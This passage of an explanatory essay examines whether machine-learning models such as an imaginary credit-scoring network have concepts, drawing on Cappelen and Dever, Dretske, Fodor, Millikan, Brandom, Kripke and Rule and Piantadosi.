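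This is good evidence that predicting text can produce much of the structure of human concepts, at least for everyday objects. But a model whose similarities match people's may still draw a concept's boundaries differently. It could place "consent" near "permission" and far from "theft", as people do, and still disagree with them about whether a "yes" obtained by lying counts as consent. A poor match would suggest that the model groups things differently from people, but it could still classify each thing correctly.

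### Features that match no human concept

All the internal tests rely on a person to recognise what the tests find. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, objects that some of a network's activity may correspond to no concept that people have. Even when a name seems to fit, it may be wrong. One method looks for neurons that respond to the parts of an image where a known concept appears. It found a neuron that seemed to detect aeroplanes in pictures of hangars, but the network might be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The method also chooses from a fixed list of concepts, so it can return the best match on the list even when none is right.

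An experiment from 2019 supports the objection. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs so that a trained network would put each one in a randomly chosen category, and then relabelled the photograph with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, when guessing would have been right 10 per cent of the time. The changes must have contained patterns that help to identify cats but that people can't see and may have no name for.

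The Golden Gate Bridge feature and Xu's similarities show that networks also learn much that people can recognise, so the objection doesn't apply to everything they learn. But researchers tend to look for features they can name and publish the ones they find, which makes it hard to estimate how much networks learn that people can't recognise.

Räz recommends combining several methods and testing them on synthetic data, where the researcher controls which attributes occur together. The lender could generate applications in which work, debt and the type of form vary independently and check whether an unnamed feature responds to any of them. If the feature responds to none, the lender can still switch it off and see which applicants' scores change.

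## When does a model have a concept at all?

A credit model could pass every test in the last section. Contrast pairs might show that it responds to irregular work and ignores the form, and switching off an internal feature might change its answers as expected. These results would still leave open whether the model has the concept of default risk or only sorts applicants as though it did.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, illustrate this question with an imaginary mortgage applicant, Lucie. A neural network, SmartCredit, scores her at 550, and the bank turns her down. The bank tells her that the number measures her creditworthiness, and she asks what makes it a measure of that. The bank shows her the network's neurons and connections, and the numbers her application produced in them. This doesn't answer her question, because the same network with different training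 might have been scoring her taste in films.

Philosophers have long asked what makes a thought or word be about one thing rather than another. We can apply their main answers to SmartCredit.

### Sorting applicants correctly

The simplest answer is that a model has the concept of default risk to the extent that it sorts loan applicants correctly, including new ones. A lender can measure this without a theory of meaning.

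A lookup table could also sort loan applicants. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that held conversations by looking up each reply in an enormous list. A lender that records ten two-valued attributes for each applicant could likewise use a table of 1,024 rows, one for each combination of values, and a clerk who couldn't read the form could match its boxes to the rows. Anyone who denies that the table has the concept must think that having one takes more than sorting. Someone who thinks sorting is enough could accept that the table has the concept, or reply that real applications vary too much for any table to cover them.

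The word "correctly" is a bigger problem, because we can't get the standard for judging a model's answers from the answers themselves. If SmartCredit gives a bad score to everyone who applied on paper, we can say that it makes mistakes about default risk, or that it correctly identifies paper applications.

### Information

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske based the standard for having a concept on how states carry information, using a fuel gauge as an example. A reading carries the information that the tank is half full if, given that reading and a working gauge, the tank is certain to be half full. On this account, a concept is roughly an internal state that carries a particular piece of information and helps control what the system does.

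SmartCredit fails this test, because nobody with a bad score is certain to default. Even an accurate score carries at most the information that someone belongs to a group in which, say, 60 per cent default. We could require only that default be more likely when the state occurs, but then too many things pass. In the lender's old records, default was also more likely when someone had ticked the box for a paper application. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) raise a similar worry in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, that any network that predicts its data well will contain states that correlate with whatever produced the data, so correlation alone doesn't make a state about anything.

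Jerry Fodor objected that if a state means whatever it reliably indicates, it can never be wrong, because anything that triggers it becomes part of what it indicates. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Suppose that horses cause a certain thought in someone, and that a cow on a dark night sometimes causes it too. We want to say that he has mistaken the cow for a horse. But the thought reliably indicates "a horse, or a cow on a dark night", which is true of the cow. Likewise, if SmartCredit gives bad scores to reliable people who have just moved house, a bad score indicates "high risk or recently moved", which is true of those people.

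Dretske replied that a learning period determines what the state means. While a teacher is correcting the learner, the state comes to indicate horses, and if a cow sets it off later, that is a mistake. Fodor answered that no clear line separates learning from later use, and that a dark cow would also have set off the state during the lessons if one had appeared. With a credit model the line is clear, because the engineers know when they fixed the weights. But by the end of training the model would already have given bad scores to recent movers, had the data included any. If the data contain a shortcut, the state indicates both the shortcut and the risk throughout training.

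Fodor's own solution was that cows cause the thought "horse" only because horses do, while horses would still cause it if cows did not. To apply this to SmartCredit, we would need to know whether it would still respond to recent movers if it stopped responding to people likely to default. The same weights produce both responses, so there may be no definite answer.

### Function

Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), asked what a state is for rather than what it indicates. Hearts are for pumping blood, because pumping by earlier hearts explains why animals have hearts now. A heart that has stopped is still for pumping, which is why we can call it defective. Similarly, a state that evolution or learning selected for tracking horses is in error when a cow triggers it.

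This extends to networks, because training is a kind of selection. Gradient descent kept the weights that brought SmartCredit's scores closer to the labels, so the scores' function is to track what the labels record. Bad scores for reliable people who have moved house therefore count as failures, which is the verdict we wanted.

Selection can still leave a signal's meaning open. Cappelen and Dever recall Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. If all the flies around it are small, dark and airborne, and nothing else is, then a frog that catches flies and a frog that catches small dark flying things do equally well. Millikan proposes looking at what uses the signal. Here that is the frog's stomach, which benefits from a dark speck only if the speck is food.

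The bank uses SmartCredit's score to decide which loans to refuse. Refusing a loan helps the bank only if the loan would have lost money, whether or not the applicant applied on paper, so "high risk" is a better reading of the score than "applied on paper". But the bank's use doesn't clearly favour reading the score as "will default", as the labels define default, because early repayment can also make a loan unprofitable. Training selected the weights for predicting the label, while the bank keeps the model because it helps profits, so the score has two functions that can conflict.

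Function also depends on history. Donald Davidson imagined a creature that forms by chance and matches a living person molecule for molecule. It has no evolutionary past, so on this account none of its states has a function. Likewise, if a random number generator happened to produce SmartCredit's exact weights, the resulting model would lack the concept of default risk, even though it would give every applicant the same score as SmartCredit.

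### Inferential role

A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), argues that this kind of reliable response is not enough to have a concept. Following Wilfrid Sellars, he holds that applying a concept means making a commitment that has consequences and needs reasons. To have the concept "red", a child who calls a ball red must understand that the ball is therefore coloured and not green, and must know what would be a reason to withdraw the claim.

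Someone who calls Lucie a high risk should be able to infer that the bank will lose money on many loans like hers, that she may still repay, and that a guarantor would reduce the loss. They should also accept that losing a job is a reason for the judgement, and that a misread bank statement is a reason to withdraw it. SmartCredit does none of this. It produces a number, another program sends the refusal, and the staff work out what follows. On Brandom's view, the staff have the concept and SmartCredit is a tool they use.

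A language model comes closer, because it can state most of these inferences when asked. But a model can state a rule without following it, like the models that explained a rhyme scheme correctly and then broke it. Brandom also requires speakers to take responsibility for what they claim. Cappelen and Dever list several theories of what this involves. One is that speakers commit to withdrawing a claim once someone shows it is false. Cappelen and Dever leave open whether a machine can follow such a norm. A model that drops any claim a user disputes, whether true or false, is not following it.

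Critics of this account ask which inferences matter. A loan officer, a regulator and a borrower draw different conclusions from "high risk", and if every inference counts, no two of them share the concept. If only some count, we need a principled way to pick them out, and Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that nobody had found one.

### Meaning from training

Cappelen and Dever's own answer to Lucie is a form of externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. They contrast SmartCredit with a short program that tests whether 5,009 is prime by dividing it by every smaller number from 2 up. The steps of that program explain why its output means "prime". SmartCredit's calculations don't explain what its output means, and Cappelen and Dever think it is a mistake to look for an explanation there, just as it would be a mistake to examine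 a dollar bill's threads to find out why it is valuable.

Cappelen and Dever adapt Saul Kripke's account of names. A person who knows almost nothing about Richard Feynman can still refer to him, because the name has been passed down a chain of speakers that began when his parents named him. SmartCredit took part in no naming and has no intention to use words as others do, so they propose that training determines what its score is about. On this view, the score expresses high risk because programmers marked past cases as high or low risk and adjusted the network until its output matched. The score can then be wrong about Lucie and still be about risk, just as someone can have false beliefs about Feynman.

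In the book's opening story, the programmers do this training with scores that human assessors gave to past applicants, but in a later chapter they use records of who defaulted. "Trained against high risk" therefore covers two different labelled concepts, an assessor's opinion of the applicant and whether the applicant actually defaulted.

Labelling errors are one of several hard cases for the proposal. Suppose Pat, a programmer, labels thousands of old loans and mistakenly marks three borrowers who repaid, A, B and C, as high risk. If the score expresses what all the borrowers marked high risk have in common, it expresses "high risk, or one of A, B and C". If it expresses what Pat meant to mark, it expresses "high risk", and the three labels are noise.

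Pat's intention gives the more natural answer here, but intention is a less satisfactory guide when the labels consistently differ from what the designers wanted, as they did in the hospital software that predicted cost instead of need. If intention decides, the software's scores were about need and were often wrong about Black patients, but if the labels decide, the scores were about cost and were mostly right. The idea that training fixes meaning doesn't settle whether the intended concept or the labelled one counts, so the theory needs a further rule for that.

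Pat also invents some borrowers to enlarge the training set and labels them by her best judgement. An imaginary borrower never repays or defaults, so the ones she labels high risk may have nothing in common except that she would consider them high risk. All the training data for a consent classifier could be like this, if the designers made up the stories and annotators judged them.

The choice of scoring rule, which sets the penalty for each error, is a subtler problem. Suppose a borrower is high risk, but one version of the model puts the probability of this at 1 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent. The Brier score, which squares the errors, gives them almost the same penalty, which Cappelen and Dever calculate as 1.960 and 1.996. Log loss, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, gives them penalties of 2 and 3, so it discourages confident mistakes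 much more.

Cappelen and Dever therefore consider two versions of their theory. In one, the model expresses the simplest property that gets a reliably low Brier score against the labels. In the other, it expresses the simplest property that gets a reliably low log loss. If bitcoin speculators are unusually hard to assess, the model might express "high risk" under the Brier version and "bitcoin speculator, or high risk and not a bitcoin speculator" under the log-loss version.

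They decide between these readings by adapting a principle of Timothy Williamson's and choosing the one that gives the model's users the most knowledge. A bank that never lends to speculators uses the score only for people like Lucie. "High risk" is then the better reading because, unlike the longer one, it gives the bank a good reason to refuse her. If the bank does lend to speculators, the longer reading has an advantage, because it is at least true of them. The same network's scores could therefore have different meanings at different banks.

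The example has two weaknesses. Under either scoring rule, a model gets the best average score by reporting the true probabilities, so a flexible network with enough data should end up with much the same scores under both. Which property is simplest also depends on the vocabulary we start from, as Goodman showed with "grue".

The hardest cases involve systems that keep revising their categories after training. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that continues to look for patterns in new patients, until it often disagrees with its original labels. It might be correcting the doctors' mistakes. It might have found a better category, because "cancer" lumps together conditions that medicine should separate. Or it might have drifted into tracking an unimportant feature of blood chemistry. They suspect that many questions about what such a system's output means have no answer yet, and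 that speakers will settle them as they get used to these systems.

Their version for lending starts with a program that predicts default. Its programmer then penalises each mistake by the money it costs the bank. The program now makes more mistakes about default but fewer about costly default, so whether it has got worse depends on what we take its "yes" to mean. Next, the programmer trains it on the bank's overall finances and no longer knows what it responds to in an application. Saying that it picks out loans that improve the bank's finances doesn't tell us what that is. If a human adviser gave that answer, we would think he was only repeating his instructions. The bank's finances are why he looks for some property, and we wanted to know which property.

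### Alien content

So far we have assumed that the score expresses a property people could name. Cappelen and Dever (2024) drop that assumption in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. They imagine a town where people have begun to die younger. A program searches medical, weather, crime and traffic records and finds a decisive factor that links some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high air pressure. The factor may fit none of our categories, such as disease or violence. Even a system that prints "Lucie is high risk" in English could be expressing something for which we have no words.

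We could not translate such output, because a translation must have the same content as the original. We might still find one of our own concepts that resembles or overlaps with the system's, or adopt the system's concept by coining a word, such as "gloobish". If "gloobish" means "having whatever feature makes the red light flash", anyone can use the word, but they learn nothing from it. If we want it to mean the feature itself, our use of the word has to depend on the system in the right way, and Cappelen and Dever admit that it is unclear what that way is.

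There has to be some limit on what counts as content, or we could find alien content anywhere. Their example is someone who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, on the grounds that rocks get their meaning from the position of their quartz crystals. Anyone who proposes a strange source of meaning has to explain how it could do what meaning does, such as determine when a statement is true. Similarly, creatures without money could have a recession if their bartering slowed down, but their all needing haircuts wouldn't count as one.

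The evidence so far doesn't show that SmartCredit's score expresses an alien property. If it did, the bank would be mistranslating the score when it told Lucie that she was a high risk. Networks use patterns that people can't see or name, as the photographs of dogs relabelled as cats showed, but a model can use such a pattern without its output being about the pattern. Similarly, a doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash is talking about measles, even if she can't describe what distinguishes the rash.

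### Being right and seeming right

Function and training both supply a standard by which a model can be wrong. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke asked whether anything about an individual could supply one. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he has always meant "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. None of his past answers rules this out. Unlike Goodman's riddle, which was about which prediction the evidence supports, Kripke's is about what makes it true that the person meant addition and not quus.

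Even if he was always disposed to answer 125, that doesn't make 125 the answer he should give, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who often forgets to carry a digit still means addition, and his answers are wrong by that standard. If whatever seemed right to him were right, he could never make a mistake.

For example, suppose that a credit model was trained only on loans under €50,000 and gives every larger loan a 5 per cent risk of default. We can call this a mistake about default risk, or a correct answer about "quisk", which equals default risk for smaller loans and 5 per cent for larger ones. The model's weights determine its answer to every possible application, but they don't determine which of these descriptions is right. Kripke made a similar point about machines, arguing that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended.

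On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein's solution is that other people treat someone as meaning addition if his answers agree with theirs often enough, and correct him when he goes wrong.

Beckmann and Queloz apply the demand for an independent standard to language models and describe two ways to meet it. Some philosophers require only that third parties can assess how someone uses the concept, and people do assess a model's answers during and after training. Others require an internal state whose function is to represent something, so that the state is in error when something else activates it. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument that training gives states such functions because it selects them for their effects.

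Public assessment is an easy condition to meet, since people check thermometers too, and SmartCredit's programmers compared every training score with a label. A stricter reading of Wittgenstein would require a concept's user to treat a correction as a reason, as a child learns to do. Adjusting weights towards a label isn't clearly the same thing.

The appeal to function creates a difficulty for the concept of consent. A language model learns distinctions because they help it predict text, so the function of a consent feature would be to predict how people write about consent. If most writers describe agreements obtained by lying as consensual, the feature works properly when it responds to those agreements, even if the correct account of consent excludes them. Fine-tuning on labels could instead give the feature the function of tracking the annotators' answers.

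Beckmann and Queloz also require more than a standard of error. In their view, a feature resembles a concept when it connects many appearances of one thing, responds most strongly to that thing, and affects what the model does, which researchers can check by steering. One of their examples is a feature for eyes that responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley, and to code that draws eyes. They rank this kind of understanding below grasping particular facts, which they rank below grasping principles that unify facts. A model can have such mechanisms and still use shallow rules of thumb, so they recommend asking which mechanism handles a given task. A credit model, for example, might rely on a general feature for financial strain for most applicants and on the paper form for the rest.

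### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a concept

Fodor argued that nobody can get a concept by learning. He took as his model of concept learning Bruner's experiments, in which subjects test guesses about a category against examples. But to test the guess that the category is "green or triangular", a subject must already be able to think of things as green or triangular. The examples only change the subject's belief about which of his existing concepts the experimenter has in mind.

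*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) traces Fodor's argument that concepts are innate through three of his works. In 1975 he argued that learning can't increase what a mind can express. In 1981 he added that most everyday concepts, even "carburettor", have no simpler concepts as parts, so people can't assemble them and must have them innately, with experience only triggering them. He wrote that he wasn't convinced himself. By 2008 he held that people can't learn even compound concepts such as "green or triangular".

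The argument fits Mitchell's program exactly. All 28 rules were in its hypothesis space before it processed any applicants, and the examples only eliminated some of them. Rule and Piantadosi point out that the argument also covers neural networks. A network's design determines which weight settings are possible, and training selects one of them. SmartCredit could represent both "irregular work" and "applied on paper" before it was trained on any loans.

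Susan Carey replied that children seem to acquire something new when they learn to count. They first learn "one, two, three, four" as a meaningless list. Then they connect the first few words with small sets of objects, notice that the next word goes with one more object, and extend the pattern to the whole list. Carey calls this bootstrapping, and argues that the resulting number concepts go beyond anything the child could represent at the start. Georges Rey objected that the child must already have been able to represent the pattern to arrive at it. On his view, bootstrapping increases what the child can do in practice but not what she could in principle express.

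Carey answered that if the potential to form a concept counts as having it, everyone already agrees that we are born with all our concepts, and the claim is empty. This seems right for Mitchell's program. Before it saw the first applicant, the program could express the rule "irregular work and high debt", but nothing favored that rule over the others it could express. If we say the program already had the concept then, we still need a word for what it gained from the examples.

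Rule and Piantadosi reply to Fodor on more general grounds. A universal computer can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory, and they argue that human minds can too. Such a mind cannot gain expressive power, so learning a concept must be something else. But real minds have limits, which learning can partly overcome. A mind that could combine only five symbols at once could not form a concept that takes six until it built two groups of three, named each group, and combined the names. STAGGER did something similar when it learned an intermediate chess concept and used it as an attribute.

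The argument from universality doesn't apply to an ordinary credit network, because the network has a fixed number of inputs and layers and can't represent a rule about anything the application form leaves out. Fodor is right about this network in that limited sense.

Rule and Piantadosi also reject the assumption that one either has a concept or lacks it. They propose using information theory to measure possession, because identifying one computation among an enormous number of possible ones takes information. For example, if the 28 rules in Mitchell's program are equally probable, identifying one takes log₂ 28, or about 4.8 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. After three applicants, two rules were left, so the program had gained about 3.8 bits and needed one more.

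Counting bits describes the program's progress better than asking whether it has the concept yet. But the count measures only how far the program has narrowed its choice, not whether that choice is the right concept. A program trained on the lender's old records could gain every bit it needed to settle on "applied on paper".

### What remains in dispute

To find out whether a dispute is only about a word, Rule and Piantadosi borrow a method from the philosopher David Chalmers, which is to ban the word and see what disagreement is left. We can try this with "concept" on a model that was trained to predict default and learned to rely on the paper form:

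| Account | Does this model have the concept of default risk? |
|---|---|
| Sorting | No, as its answers show once the form and the risk come apart |
| Information | At most while paper applicants default more often |
| Function | Yes, but it performs its function badly |
| Training (Cappelen and Dever) | Yes, and it is often wrong |
| Inferential role | No, and removing the shortcut would not help |

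Supporters of all five accounts can agree on which scores the model gives, what its labels recorded, and why it will fail when the lender stops taking paper forms. They can also recommend the same repair: adding borrowers who break the pattern to the training data. They may still dispute whether the model misapplies the concept of default risk or applies a different concept, but that dispute is about the word "concept", since the answer changes neither the predictions nor the repair.

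Other disagreements remain after the ban. People who accept every figure about the hospital software can still disagree about whether it was faulty, because they disagree about whether to judge it by cost or by need. Examining the network wouldn't settle that. The inferential account also identifies a real difference in ability. If a bank halves its monthly instalments, a loan officer who understands why people default can work out that some former bad risks are now good ones. SmartCredit can't if it has only learned which applicants defaulted under the old terms. Whether we call this a missing concept or missing knowledge, the bank would be wrong to expect the same of SmartCredit as of the loan officer.

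A bank could also use a model's score without asking what it means. Cappelen and Dever describe a view on which a model's output has no content and is only evidence, as smoke is evidence of fire. They prefer their own approach but think this one deserves a proper defence. On this view, the bank would ask how reliable a score of 550 is for applicants like Lucie. If it were unreliable for them, she could challenge the refusal without first establishing what the number meant.
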